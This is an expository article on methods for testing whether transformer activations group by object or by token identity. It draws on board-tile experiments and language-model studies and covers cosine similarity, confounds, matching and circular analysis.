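# Measuring whether transformer representations cluster by object or by token identity

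## Objects, tokens and layers: the background

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and revises those vectors step by step until they yield a prediction. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Researchers also train transformers on images, board games and other material that can be divided into discrete pieces, called tokens. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a single tile on a tiled board.

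The same token can refer to different objects. "Georgia" is both a country in the Caucasus and a state in the US. Different tokens can also refer to the same object, as when a text mentions Mark Twain in one sentence and Samuel Clemens in the next. A transformer computes a separate vector for each occurrence, so we can ask whether vectors are more similar when occurrences share a token or when they refer to the same object.

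*Token identity* means which vocabulary item appears at a position, regardless of the surrounding tokens. An *object* is the underlying thing that several tokens belong to or refer to, such as a person with two names or a fixed pattern of tiles.

### From tokens to vectors

A transformer has a fixed vocabulary, a numbered list of all the tokens it can process, and stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of the words "thanks for all the", numbered 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The network takes the rows with those numbers from its table of embeddings, and these four rows are its first representation of the text. Training sets the values in the table, which then stay fixed. The lookup does not depend on the surrounding words, so the row for "Georgia" is the same in an article about Tbilisi as in one about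 Atlanta.

In the simplest scheme for representing word order, the network adds a second vector to each embedding that depends only on position, so "Georgia" as the third word and as the ninth start from somewhat different sums. Many recent language models use rotary position embeddings instead. According to *Curved Inference* (2025), these models add no position vector at the start and introduce position later, during attention. Two occurrences of a token therefore start as identical vectors.

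### What each layer adds

After the lookup, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Large language models have from a dozen to about a hundred of them, and the small networks that researchers build for study may have three. Each layer has two parts: an attention sublayer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which many texts call the feedforward sublayer. Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an update of the same length and adds it on. In words, the equation in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is:

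vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention update + MLP update

Jurafsky and Martin call the running sum at one token position the residual stream, an idea they take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An *activation* is the network's vector for one token position at one point in this computation. The running sum is an activation, and so is an attention update before the network adds it to the sum.

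In a simplified version of attention, the network computes a score between a given position and each position it can draw on by taking the dot product of their vectors (multiplying them number by number and adding up the results). It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, then outputs the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. In the full version, learned matrices first transform each vector in three ways, one for each side of the comparison and one for the content that is summed, and several such computations run in parallel.

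The MLP, by contrast, applies the same function to each position separately. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. Suppose two occurrences of "bank" start from the same vector. Any number of MLPs in a row would give them the same updates, so any later difference between the vectors comes from attention or from information about position. In a sentence about a walk along a pond and the trees on its bank, attention can add information from "pond" to the vector at "bank". In a sentence about a loan, it can add different information.

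Most language models work from left to right, so a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. Jurafsky and Martin give a pair of sentences in which a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but the sentences are identical up to and including "it". A left-to-right model therefore has the same activation at that word in both cases, at every layer. Networks that use the whole input at once do not have this restriction.

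To predict the next token, a language model converts each vector from its last layer into a score for every item in the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin describe the early layers as representing the current token and the highest layers as usually representing the following one. Since the layers at both ends represent tokens, the middle layers are the natural place to look for any grouping of activations by object.

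### The question in text and in tiles

The word "Georgia" can refer to the country or the US state. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) plotted the activations for this word in Llama-2 7B, a language model with 32 layers. At layer 0, before any attention, the activations for the two meanings overlapped, as expected, because the embedding lookup gives the word the same vector in both cases. By layer 8 they had separated into two groups.

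The opposite case is a single object with several names. One example in the same study is the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also been called Taugrés. The vectors for the two names start apart, and the network would have to bring them together.

Natural text makes it difficult to compare the two cases fairly. The country and the state appear in different kinds of article, and one name for a team may be far more common than another. An artificial example allows a fairer comparison. Suppose that pattern A contains tiles 3 and 5, and pattern B contains tiles 3 and 7. The activations for tile 3 in A and tile 3 in B form a *same-token pair*, because they come from the same token in different objects. The activations for tile 3 in A and tile 5 in A form a *same-object pair*, because they come from different tokens in the same object. The question is which pair is more similar.

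In *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023) compared clustering by object and by token in small transformers trained to fill in hidden tiles on a board. They found that at certain points in the network, most clearly in the attention updates, pairs with the same token had moved apart and pairs from the same object had moved closer together.

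### Cosine similarity

"Similar" needs a definition. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Take u = (3, 2) and v = (2, 3). The dot product is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Both vectors have length √(9 + 4) = √13. The cosine similarity is therefore 12/13, or about 0.92. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for perpendicular vectors, to 1 for vectors that point the same way.

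The division removes the effect of length. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, notes that the plain dot product is biased by the vectors' lengths. Doubling u to (6, 4) doubles both its length and the dot product, which becomes 24, so the cosine similarity remains 12/13.

Vectors with two entries are also enough to show how a layer can reverse the order of the pairs. Let the embedding of tile 3 be (1, 0) and that of tile 5 be (0, 1). Suppose that attention adds the update (a, a) to every tile in pattern A and (a, −a) to every tile in pattern B, where a sets the size of the update. With a = 2, tile 3 in A becomes (3, 2) and tile 5 in A becomes (2, 3), which are the vectors from the calculation above. Tile 3 in B becomes (3, −2). Its similarity to tile 3 in A is (9 − 4)/13, or about 0.38, although the two started out identical. Other values of a give other results:

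| Size of update (a) | Same-token pair | Same-object pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The two similarities are equal when a = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The activations group by token below that value and by object above it. The updates alone group by object for any a above zero, because the two tiles in pattern A receive identical updates (similarity 1), while the updates to tile 3 in A and in B are perpendicular (similarity 0). An attention update can therefore carry a strong signal about the object while the running sum still groups by token, because the original embedding is large compared with the update.

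The arithmetic is the same for real activations, though they are longer (64 numbers in the networks of Ferry and colleagues, 4,096 in Llama-2 7B) and their updates vary between tokens and inputs.

### What counts as a cluster

Activations *cluster* by a property, as the term is used here, if they are more similar on average within groups that share the property than between groups. The groups don't have to form separate clumps. If pairs within a group have an average similarity of 0.5 and pairs from different groups average 0.4, the activations cluster to some degree, even if the two distributions overlap heavily and a plot shows a single cloud. Whether a difference is large enough to report is a statistical question.

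The weak definition is reasonable because, as Ferry and colleagues argue, a network does not have to move related activations to a single point to treat them alike. It may be enough for a few units (single coordinates of the activation vector) to fall within a range that later layers can respond to. The remaining units can vary with other things, such as the token or its place in the pattern. A comparison over the whole vector may then show only faint grouping, or none, even if a comparison over the right few units shows strong grouping. A weak result for the whole vector is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the distinction.

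Activations can also cluster by object and by token at once, with same-object pairs and same-token pairs both more similar than pairs that share neither. In the table above, the difference is one of degree, and there is a wide middle range where both similarities are well above zero. Activations "group by object" when the object affects similarity more than the token does at that point in the network.

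### Why the answer matters

Some grouping by token occurs by default, because two occurrences of a token start with identical or nearly identical vectors, and layers add to those vectors instead of replacing them. Similarity between same-token pairs, even in a late layer, may therefore come entirely from the initial embeddings. In the tile task, a network could even carry the embedding of a visible tile unchanged to the output, since this embedding already determines the correct answer for that position. Ferry and colleagues mention this as a possible argument for leaving visible tiles out of the search for object groupings, although their own networks altered the activations of those tiles.

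Grouping by object is harder to produce from token embeddings alone when the objects share tokens. A tile that occurs in several patterns has the same embedding in all of them, so the embedding cannot encode which pattern the tile is in. Consistent with this, Ferry and colleagues found no particular grouping by object among the embeddings. Background tiles, however, never form part of a pattern, so training could encode the category "background" directly in their embeddings. These embeddings were already more similar to each other than to those of the object tiles before the first layer. Similarity between background tiles in later layers may therefore come partly from the embeddings, whereas a grouping by pattern could not.

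If activations group by pattern, the network has inferred the patterns from context, because its input does not identify them and it was trained only to fill in tiles, without pattern labels. The result therefore bears on the larger debate over whether networks that learn only to predict their input recover the structure that produced it.

Two tiles in the same pattern can have similar representations even if the model does not detect the pattern itself. The tiles have mostly the same neighbours, so an attention sublayer that only averaged the neighbours would give both tiles similar updates. Similarity also does not show whether later layers use the grouping. Testing that requires an experiment in which researchers alter the activations and observe the output.

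There is some evidence that poor grouping by object leads language models to give inconsistent answers. Sakata and colleagues found that activations for an organisation's names are more confused with those of other entities when the names differ greatly in spelling. They then asked Llama-2 7B for founding dates and headquarters under each name, for 20 organisations whose names were similar and 20 whose names varied widely. On average, the most common answer made up 71% of the answers for organisations with similar names, but only 39% for the others. For example, the model gave 1919 as the founding date of the "Red Crescent" but 1934 for the "Red Crescent Society". The gap does not establish that poor grouping causes the inconsistency, because names that vary widely may also be rarer in the training data, and the comparison changed nothing inside the model.

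More grouping by object is not always better. Sakata and colleagues doubt that a model should map all mentions of an entity to a single point, and they suggest that some overlap between entities may be useful, for instance if painters, musicians and novelists lie close together as artists. Grouping by object is also not enough for the tile task. To fill in a hidden tile, a network must identify both the pattern and the tile's place within it, and then output a token.

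## Building data in which objects and tokens come apart

Comparing grouping by object with grouping by token requires data in which object and token vary separately. Each token has to occur in several objects, and each object has to contain several tokens. Statisticians call this a crossed design. If every token belonged to only one object, there would be no pairs with the same token in different objects, and if every object consisted of a single token, there would be no pairs with different tokens in the same object.

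Any two tiles in a crossed dataset form one of four kinds of pair. Suppose that pattern A contains tile 3 twice and tile 5 once, and that pattern B contains tiles 3 and 7:

| | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same object | Tile 3 and the other tile 3, both in A | Tile 3 and tile 5, both in A (a same-object pair) |
| Different objects | Tile 3 in A and tile 3 in B (a same-token pair) | Tile 5 in A and tile 7 in B |

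To tell whether the network groups tiles by object or by token, we can compare pairs that share only an object with pairs that share only a token. Grouping by object makes the same-object pairs' activations more similar than the same-token pairs', and grouping by token does the reverse. Pairs that share both should have similar activations under either kind of grouping, and pairs that share neither should have less similar ones, so those pairs don't help distinguish the two.

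As a rough model, let b be the average similarity of two tiles that share nothing, o the increase from sharing an object and t the increase from sharing a token. Same-object pairs then average b + o and same-token pairs b + t, so the comparison measures the difference, o − t. The baseline b cancels, which is useful because it varies a great deal between networks. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between last-token activations of different prompts was about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 in a Pythia model, so a similarity of 0.8 would be unusually high in the first two models and ordinary in the third.

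The difference o − t is zero both when object and token matter equally and when neither matters. Pairs that share neither object nor token are also worth recording, because they give an estimate of b, which distinguishes the two cases.

Natural language has ambiguous names like "Georgia" and many entities with several names, which Sakata and colleagues studied, but researchers can't set how often each occurs. They have more control with artificial languages, tiled boards and games with permuted vocabularies.

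### The board dataset

Ferry and colleagues generated their boards from a vocabulary of 21 tokens: ten for backgrounds, ten for objects, and one "unknown" token for hidden tiles. Each dataset has ten objects, and each object is a fixed 3 by 3 grid of tokens drawn at random, with replacement, from the ten object tokens. The same token can therefore appear several times in one object and also in other objects.

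The probability that an object contains a particular token at least once is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61. An average object thus has about six distinct tokens, and an average token occurs in about six of the ten objects. In roughly one dataset in eighty, at least one token occurs in only one object or in none.

The generator picks one background token and fills a board of 8 by 8 or 10 by 10 tiles with it. It then places one or more objects at random and replaces some of the tiles with the unknown token. In one experiment, Ferry and colleagues used 1,000 boards with one object each and hid 25% of the tiles.

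The network receives the board with some tiles hidden and has to reconstruct the original. For every position, it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct token. The value of −log p is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Attention covers the whole board, so even the prediction for an object's top left tile can use information from the other eight.

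Hidden background tiles are easy to fill in, because every visible background tile has the same token. The token in a hidden object tile depends on which object the tile belongs to. Any two objects have the same token at a given position with probability 1/10. If the network has located the object on the board, then on average only 0.9 other objects out of nine match one visible tile, and 0.09 match two. With a quarter of the tiles hidden, between six and seven of the object's nine tiles remain visible on average, which is nearly always enough to identify it.

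The networks learned the task. Ferry and colleagues settled on three layers with two attention heads each. The median run with this configuration perfectly reconstructed all test boards with one object and about 91% of those with two.

The full dataset also contains five *composite objects*, each made of four ordinary objects in a 2 by 2 arrangement. The composites have 20 places for ten objects, so an object appears in them twice on average, much as tokens recur across objects. Composites complicate the interpretation, because a network might represent an object only to predict the objects next to it. Ferry and colleagues therefore trained other networks on data without composites and still found clear groupings by object.

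Whether a network represents composites depends on which tiles are hidden during training. When training hid only scattered tiles, each object remained recognisable from its own visible tiles, and the networks developed no linearly separable representation of the composite. They developed one when training also hid whole objects within a composite, which the network could recover only from neighbouring objects. A missing cluster can therefore mean that the task never required the distinction, so the masking scheme deserves as much attention as the objects.

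Another variant has *fuzzy objects*, in which some positions can hold any of several tokens, as a face can have open or closed eyes. One experiment used ten such objects, each in two versions, to test whether the network treats both versions as the same object.

### How many pairs of each kind

Ten objects of nine tiles make 90 slots, where a slot is one place in one object. There are 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs of slots. Each object contributes 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 of them, so 360 pairs lie within an object and 3,645 run between objects. Because the generator draws every token independently from ten, two slots hold the same token with probability 0.1. The expected counts follow:

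| Kind of pair | Expected number | Of these, at the same place in the object |
|---|---|---|
| Same object, same token | 36 | 0 |
| Same object, different tokens (same-object pairs) | 324 | 0 |
| Different objects, same token (same-token pairs) | 364.5 | 40.5 |
| Different objects, different tokens | 3,280.5 | 364.5 |

The two groups of pairs that matter for the test are close in size. Together they make up about 17% of all pairs, while more than 80% of pairs share nothing.

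Among these slot pairs, 10% share a token both within objects and between them, but objects recur on many boards, which raises the within-object rate. Suppose two boards both show object A, and we pick one of its tiles from each board at random. The tiles come from the same slot with probability 1/9, in which case they must match, and otherwise they match with probability 1/10. Overall, they share a token 20% of the time, compared with 10% for tiles from different objects. Comparing all same-object pairs with all different-object pairs would therefore credit some of the token's effect to the object. Comparing only the two mixed kinds of pair avoids this.

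Same-token pairs are also unevenly distributed across tokens. A token that fills 14 slots forms 91 pairs with itself, while one that fills five slots forms ten. Common tokens can therefore dominate the average and skew it if their embeddings are unusual. One solution is to average the similarities within each token first, then across tokens.

### Differences that the pairs bring with them

Same-object pairs and same-token pairs differ in more than the object and the token, and similarity measures easily pick up these other differences. Neuroscientists encountered this problem with brain scans. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) showed that the dominant method of estimating activity patterns adds spurious structure to the similarities between them.

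On the boards, one such difference is the token's place within the object. A standard object has one fixed token at each place, so two different tokens from the same object always come from different places. One in nine same-token pairs comes from the same place, such as the top left corner of two objects.

This matters because activations do carry information about place. Ferry and colleagues tried to limit this by supplying position separately to every attention sublayer and MLP, instead of adding a position vector to the embeddings, so that the network would rely less on the running sum to carry it. Even so, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a label from activations) could identify a hidden tile's place within its object at most stages from the middle of the second layer onward, though not at the last attention update, where grouping by object is especially clear. When the researchers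 altered the information about place, the network's predictions changed.

If sharing a place makes activations more similar, it raises the average similarity of same-token pairs and makes it harder to find that objects matter more than tokens. The bias is probably small. If a shared place adds 0.2 to the cosine similarity, the average over all same-token pairs rises by 0.2/9, or about 0.02.

The board produces a bias in the other direction. When each board has one object, two tiles of the same object can come from the same board, but the two tiles of a same-token pair can't, because they belong to different objects. With 1,000 boards and ten objects, each object appears on about 100 boards, so a pair of slots in that object yields about 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of activations. In about 100 of these pairs, or 1%, both activations come from the same board.

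Activations from a single board share more than the object, including the background token, the object's location and the set of hidden tiles. Schulte and Rügamer make a similar point about language models. An earlier study found that the cosine similarity between tokens of the same prompt rises over the layers of Llama, which they expect because the network updates a prompt's tokens jointly and the same tokens influence all of them. When they compared different prompts, average similarity barely changed from layer to layer.

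When only 1% of same-object pairs come from the same board, they barely change the average similarity. Even if all of them had a similarity of 1 and the other same-object pairs averaged 0.5, the overall average would be only 0.505. But with 100 boards the share rises to 10%, and with one board per object every same-object pair comes from the same board, so the comparison would be worthless.

Using only cross-board pairs fixes this. It removes 1% of the same-object pairs and none of the others, and the background then matches in 10% of pairs of both kinds. A brain-imaging study, *Maintenance and transformation of representational formats during working memory prioritization*, applied the same rule. It compared same-category pairs with different-category pairs, taking the two items in each pair from different trials, because signals recorded close together in time correlate for reasons unrelated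 to category.

Hidden tiles also need separate treatment. They all enter the network as the unknown token, so by the definition used here they share a token identity even when their correct answers differ. Their activations are also quite different from those of visible tiles. Ferry and colleagues found that the first two directions of variation at each stage corresponded roughly to background versus object and hidden versus visible, and together explained 38% of the variance on average. A hidden tile and a visible tile may therefore look dissimilar for reasons unrelated to objects. Comparing visible object tiles only with each other removes this problem.

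### Matching on position

Position is a more serious confound in photographs. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, and patches of the same object usually lie close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained probes to judge from two patches' activations whether the patches belong to the same object. For the largest objects in one model, the average probability that a probe gave to the correct answer, "same", fell from 0.74 when the two were less than three patches apart to 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 patches apart. A high overall score could therefore come largely from nearby pairs.

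Singal uses stratified matching to control for variables such as distance. Pairs are sorted into bins by distance, the effect is measured within each bin, and the results are combined in a weighted average. Probes seemed to do 8 to 10 percentage points better on partly hidden objects, but this advantage disappeared after matching on object size. Probes were also worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two of different classes, and this gap was still 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on size.

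Stratified matching suits the board dataset well. The nine places form 36 combinations of two different places, such as top left with centre, and each combination is a bin. In each bin, the ten objects supply an average of 10 × 0.9 = 9 same-object pairs. Each of the 45 pairs of objects can fill the bin in two ways (A's top left with B's centre, or the reverse), which gives an average of 90 × 0.1 = 9 same-token pairs. Across all the bins, each group averages 324 pairs. The counts in a particular dataset vary around nine, so the bins need weights. Matching discards the same-token pairs that share a place, 40.5 on average, because there are no same-object pairs to match them.

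Fuzzy objects, whose tiles can differ between versions, could provide same-object pairs with different tokens at the same position. For example, the top left corner of object A might hold tile 3 in one version and tile 5 in the other. Researchers could compare this pair with a same-token pair, in which the top left corners of two different objects hold the same tile.

Another approach is to construct an image in which different objects have matching patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used four identical pictures of a red car and divided each into patches along exactly the same grid. Corresponding patches had the same content and the same place within the car, and differed only in which car they belonged to. They subtracted the activations of one car from those of each of the other three, patch by patch.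 The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars, so the model distinguished the copies.

This design matches the place within the object, but it can't match the location in the image. Li and colleagues point out that identical patches would have the same activations if the network had no information about their location. They also note that identical patches are rare in natural images, and for their main results they trained a probe on labelled photographs instead. Generated boards, however, can easily include exact repeats.

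### When a token gives away its group

If a token belongs to only one group, its embedding can encode that group, as the embeddings of Ferry and colleagues' background tokens do. If the objects shared no tokens, the embeddings of object tokens could do the same, and a researcher might find a cluster for pattern A even if the network had not used context.

When the two groups are background and object, the cell for the same token in different groups is empty, because no token serves as background on one board and as part of an object on another. A dataset could fill the cell by giving some tokens both roles. The network would then have to infer the role of those tokens from the neighbouring tiles, because the token alone would no longer determine it.

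In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) also used tokens that reveal their group, but to study how small networks infer a cause from its effects. Their training sequences consist of groups of three tokens, each from one of three contexts. In every context, a "parent" variable is plus or minus with equal probability. Two "child" variables each take the parent's value with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context, and the opposite value otherwise. The three tokens appear in random order.

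Predicting the parent requires combining the evidence from its children. In the context with probability 0.8, one plus child makes a plus parent 80% likely. Two plus children raise this to 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%, and one child of each value makes it 50%. The researchers trained 45 networks, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters. In one context per network, they never trained it to predict the parent after both children. The networks' predictions there were less accurate than in the other two contexts but far better than a random baseline, so they had carried over some of what they learned.

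Each context has six tokens of its own, one for each value of each variable, and shares none of them with the others. With a separator, the vocabulary comes to 19 tokens. A single token therefore reveals its context, its variable and its value, and the embedding can hold all three. Mohammadpour and Franke found variable and value there. They subtracted the mean of each context's six embeddings and split what remained into three parts:

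centred embedding = variable part + value part + interaction

The variable part was the largest. The plus and minus embeddings of a variable were also further apart in contexts where children follow the parent more reliably. This structure exists before attention combines any tokens. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the six tokens of a context have in common, so the context can't produce the pattern. The subtraction doesn't create same-token pairs across contexts. A test of whether activations group by context would have nothing to compare with the embeddings.

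Evidence about the parent depends on more than one token. After attention, the activation at the second token is close to the average of both tokens' contributions, so two children with the same value shift it in a common direction, while the contributions of two children with opposite values cancel out. When the researchers shifted activations along this direction, the predictions for the parent and the other child changed together, closely following Bayes' rule.

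Here the comparison can partly cross tokens with evidence. One child's plus token can follow either value of the other child, so the same token can end a sequence that favours a plus parent or one with balanced evidence. Different tokens can also end sequences with the same evidence, as when two plus children appear in either order. The crossing is incomplete because a two-child sequence ending in a plus token can never favour a minus parent.

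## Recording activations and comparing them in pairs

A researcher passes fresh boards through a trained network, saves the activations at chosen points, labels them by object and token, and computes the cosine similarity of each pair. The harder part is deciding which activations to compare, which of their units to include, and what similarity to expect from a network that has learned nothing about objects.

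### Twelve recording points

The network of Ferry and colleagues has a learned vector of 32 numbers for each board position, which is the same in all three layers. A sublayer's input for a tile is the 64 normalised units of the running sum, followed by the 32 numbers for the tile's position.

If z is the running sum at the start of a layer and P is the position vector, the layer computes:

y = z + attention(norm(z), P)

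output = y + MLP(norm(y), P)

Ferry and colleagues recorded four vectors per tile in each layer, which makes twelve stages:

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Attention update | What attention adds to the running sum |
| MLP input | The running sum with the attention update (y) |
| MLP update | What the MLP adds to the running sum |
| Layer output | The running sum with both updates |

These twelve measurements are not independent, because the sums contain the updates. If an attention update groups strongly by object and is large compared with the sum it is added to, the MLP input will also group strongly by object.

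The starting embeddings are a useful thirteenth stage because two visible tiles with the same token must have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 there. Any other value points to an error in the recording or the labels.

Recording activations before rather than after layer normalisation can also change their cosine similarities. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's units from each unit, rescales the result, then multiplies each unit by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Rescaling leaves cosines unchanged, but the other operations can change them.

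### From boards to cosines

In their main comparison, Ferry and colleagues use 1,000 random boards with one object each, which should be new to the network. An 8 by 8 board has 36 locations for a 3 by 3 object, so ten objects and ten backgrounds give only 3,600 complete boards, and training may well include all of them. But the network receives each board with 16 of its 64 tiles hidden, and there are about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose those tiles, so a freshly generated input is almost certainly new. For a stricter test, a researcher could exclude some combinations of object and location from training entirely.

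The 1,000 boards contain 9,000 object tiles, of which about 6,750 are visible when a quarter of the tiles are hidden. At each stage, the visible tiles form about 22.8 million pairs, including about 1.8 million same-object pairs and 2 million same-token pairs. We can compare all of them without sampling. If we divide each activation by its length and stack the results as the rows of a matrix X, the product of X and its transpose contains every cosine. This 6,750 by 6,750 table takes about 180 megabytes in single precision. We then use the labels for object, token, place and board to select the entries for each kind of pair.

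### Visible and hidden tiles

Ferry and colleagues plotted background and object tiles separately and found that hidden and visible tiles moved closer together from stage to stage and overlapped at the last one. An analysis that mixed hidden and visible tiles could therefore show similarity rising through the network only because the hidden tiles were becoming more like the visible ones.

The main comparison excludes hidden tiles, but a separate comparison can cover them, using the correct answer in place of the token. Hidden tiles all start from the same embedding, so nothing initially favours grouping by answer. But the network has to work out the answer by the end, which should bring tiles with the same answer together in the last stages.

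Ferry and colleagues tested whether hidden tiles carry the same information about objects as visible ones. They trained a probe to identify the object from visible tiles, then tested it on hidden tiles. The probe's accuracy rose through the network and was perfect at the attention layers where visible tiles had grouped by object, so at those layers the network represents the object in much the same way for both kinds of tile.

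### All 64 units or the ten most informative

The simplest comparison uses the whole activation. Ferry and colleagues computed cosine similarities over all 64 units, sorted them by object, and found that tiles of the same object were more similar at key stages. But their direct comparison of same-object and same-token pairs used only the ten units with the most *mutual information* with the object.

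The mutual information between a unit U and the object O is the amount by which the unit's value reduces uncertainty about the object:

I(U; O) = H(O) − H(O | U)

H(O) is the uncertainty, or entropy, about the object before we know the unit's value, and H(O | U) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With ten equally common objects, H(O) is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A unit that identifies the object exactly scores 3.32 bits, and an unrelated unit scores zero.

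Comparing only selected units can reveal a grouping that the other units obscure. When Ferry and colleagues used the ten units that best separated background from object tiles, background tiles were significantly more similar to each other than when all units were included.

Cosines over ten units also vary more by chance. The cosine between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of units. That is 0.125 for 64 units and 0.32 for ten, so a cosine of 0.3 is unusual with 64 units but ordinary with ten. If the researcher chooses a new set of ten units at each stage, the points on a curve across stages also come from different units.

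### Choosing and testing on the same boards

Some units will seem informative about objects by chance. If a researcher picks units because they separate the objects on a set of boards and then measures the separation on the same boards, these chance patterns count as evidence. Statisticians call this circular analysis, or double dipping.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on how fast nerve cells fire, so they split the cells by their activity before the treatment. The quiet cells then appear to speed up, but cells that were quiet partly by chance will tend to be more active at the next measurement regardless of the treatment.

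Circular analysis was widespread in neuroscience. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 42% of the papers and could not tell whether another 14% contained one.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also showed how large the error can be. They chose voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) using all of their data before dividing it into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier then seemed to identify both the kind of object a person was looking at and the task the person was doing, each with over 90% accuracy. Replacing the scans with random numbers gave equivalent results. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance (50%). On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell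 to chance, which showed that the circular analysis had created that effect. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so that effect was real but had been inflated.

The researcher can fix this by choosing the units on one half of the boards and computing the cosines on the other. They can then swap the halves and average the results, as long as they select the units again after the swap. All the tiles from a board have to stay in the same half, because they share much of their accidental variation. For the same reason, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing brain scans by scanning run.

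Ferry and colleagues do not state whether they chose units on separate boards. A rough calculation suggests how much this matters. If we sort a unit's values into ten bins, a unit unrelated to the objects will still show mutual information of about

(10 − 1)(10 − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where N is the number of independent observations. Counting each board as one observation, 1,000 boards give 0.06 bits, which is small compared with the maximum of 3.32. Fifty boards would give 1.2 bits. Reusing the same 1,000 boards would therefore have changed little at stages where units carry strong information about objects. It could matter more where the information is weak.

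The ten objects contain different mixtures of tokens, which introduces an error that separate boards do not remove. If tile 3 occurs four times in pattern A and never in pattern C, a unit that registers only the presence of tile 3 also carries information about the pattern. When each object has nine tokens drawn from a set of ten, knowing the token alone gives about 0.8 bits of information about the object on average. A unit that responds only to tokens could therefore outrank one that carries a little real information about objects, even on new boards, since they show the same objects. To avoid this, we can compute the mutual information separately for each token and average the results, so that a unit scores only if it distinguishes between objects that contain the same token.

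### A choice that favours objects

Even a perfectly accurate selection affects the comparison. Suppose that one half of each activation depends only on the object and the other half only on the token. The halves are equally long, and different objects or different tokens have perpendicular vectors. Over the whole activation, same-object and same-token pairs both have a cosine of 0.5:

| Units in the comparison | Same-object pair | Same-token pair |
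|---|---|---|
| All units | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Object units only | 1 | 0 |
| Token units only | 0 | 1 |

The cosines over object units are correct, but they come from the part of the activation where objects are certain to score well. Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish between distorted results and the selective reporting of accurate ones, and this is the second kind of problem. Using more boards or separate boards would give the same numbers, because noise plays no part here.

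To treat the two properties equally, the researcher also chooses the ten units with the most information about the token and repeats the comparison on the same pairs. If same-object pairs are more similar even over these units, the object clearly matters more at that stage. If each selection favours its own property, as in the table, the network carries both kinds of information in different units, and the comparison over all 64 units shows which has the larger effect on similarity. Random sets of ten units are a neutral baseline, because their cosines have the same chance variation but the selection favours neither property.

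Ferry and colleagues don't describe a corresponding cosine test for token identity. The comparison over ten object units can show that object information is present and that tiles of an object converge along those units, but not that the activation as a whole groups by object more than by token. The comparison over all 64 units comes closer to testing this, but the published version sorts tiles only by object.

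### Shared directions and large units

Cosines ignore the length of a vector, but they are affected by a direction common to all activations. The earlier vectors were (3, 2) for tile 3 in A, (2, 3) for tile 5 in A and (3, −2) for tile 3 in B. The cosine was 0.92 for the same-object pair and 0.38 for the same-token pair. If we give all three vectors a third entry of 10, the cosines rise to 112/113 (0.99) and 105/113 (0.93). The gap shrinks from 0.54 to 0.06, although the differences between the vectors are unchanged.

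Language model activations often have a large common part like this, and researchers call them *anisotropic*, meaning they favour some directions over others. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this anisotropy in three early language models. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the activations of two randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

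Ethayarajh points out that a cosine similarity of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word would normally mean that context hardly matters, but if random words average 0.99, it means that context matters a lot. He therefore subtracted each layer's estimated average for random words from the similarities measured in that layer. On the boards, this average is calculated from the pairs that share nothing.

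Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) did not use such a baseline in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, a study of words with two meanings. They found the two meanings furthest apart in the middle layers. They argue that the common direction can't explain this, because other researchers have found it strongest in the middle layers of such models, where it should make meanings look more alike. The argument is sensible, but it relies on measurements from other studies. As a more direct control, they compared words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for words with two meanings.

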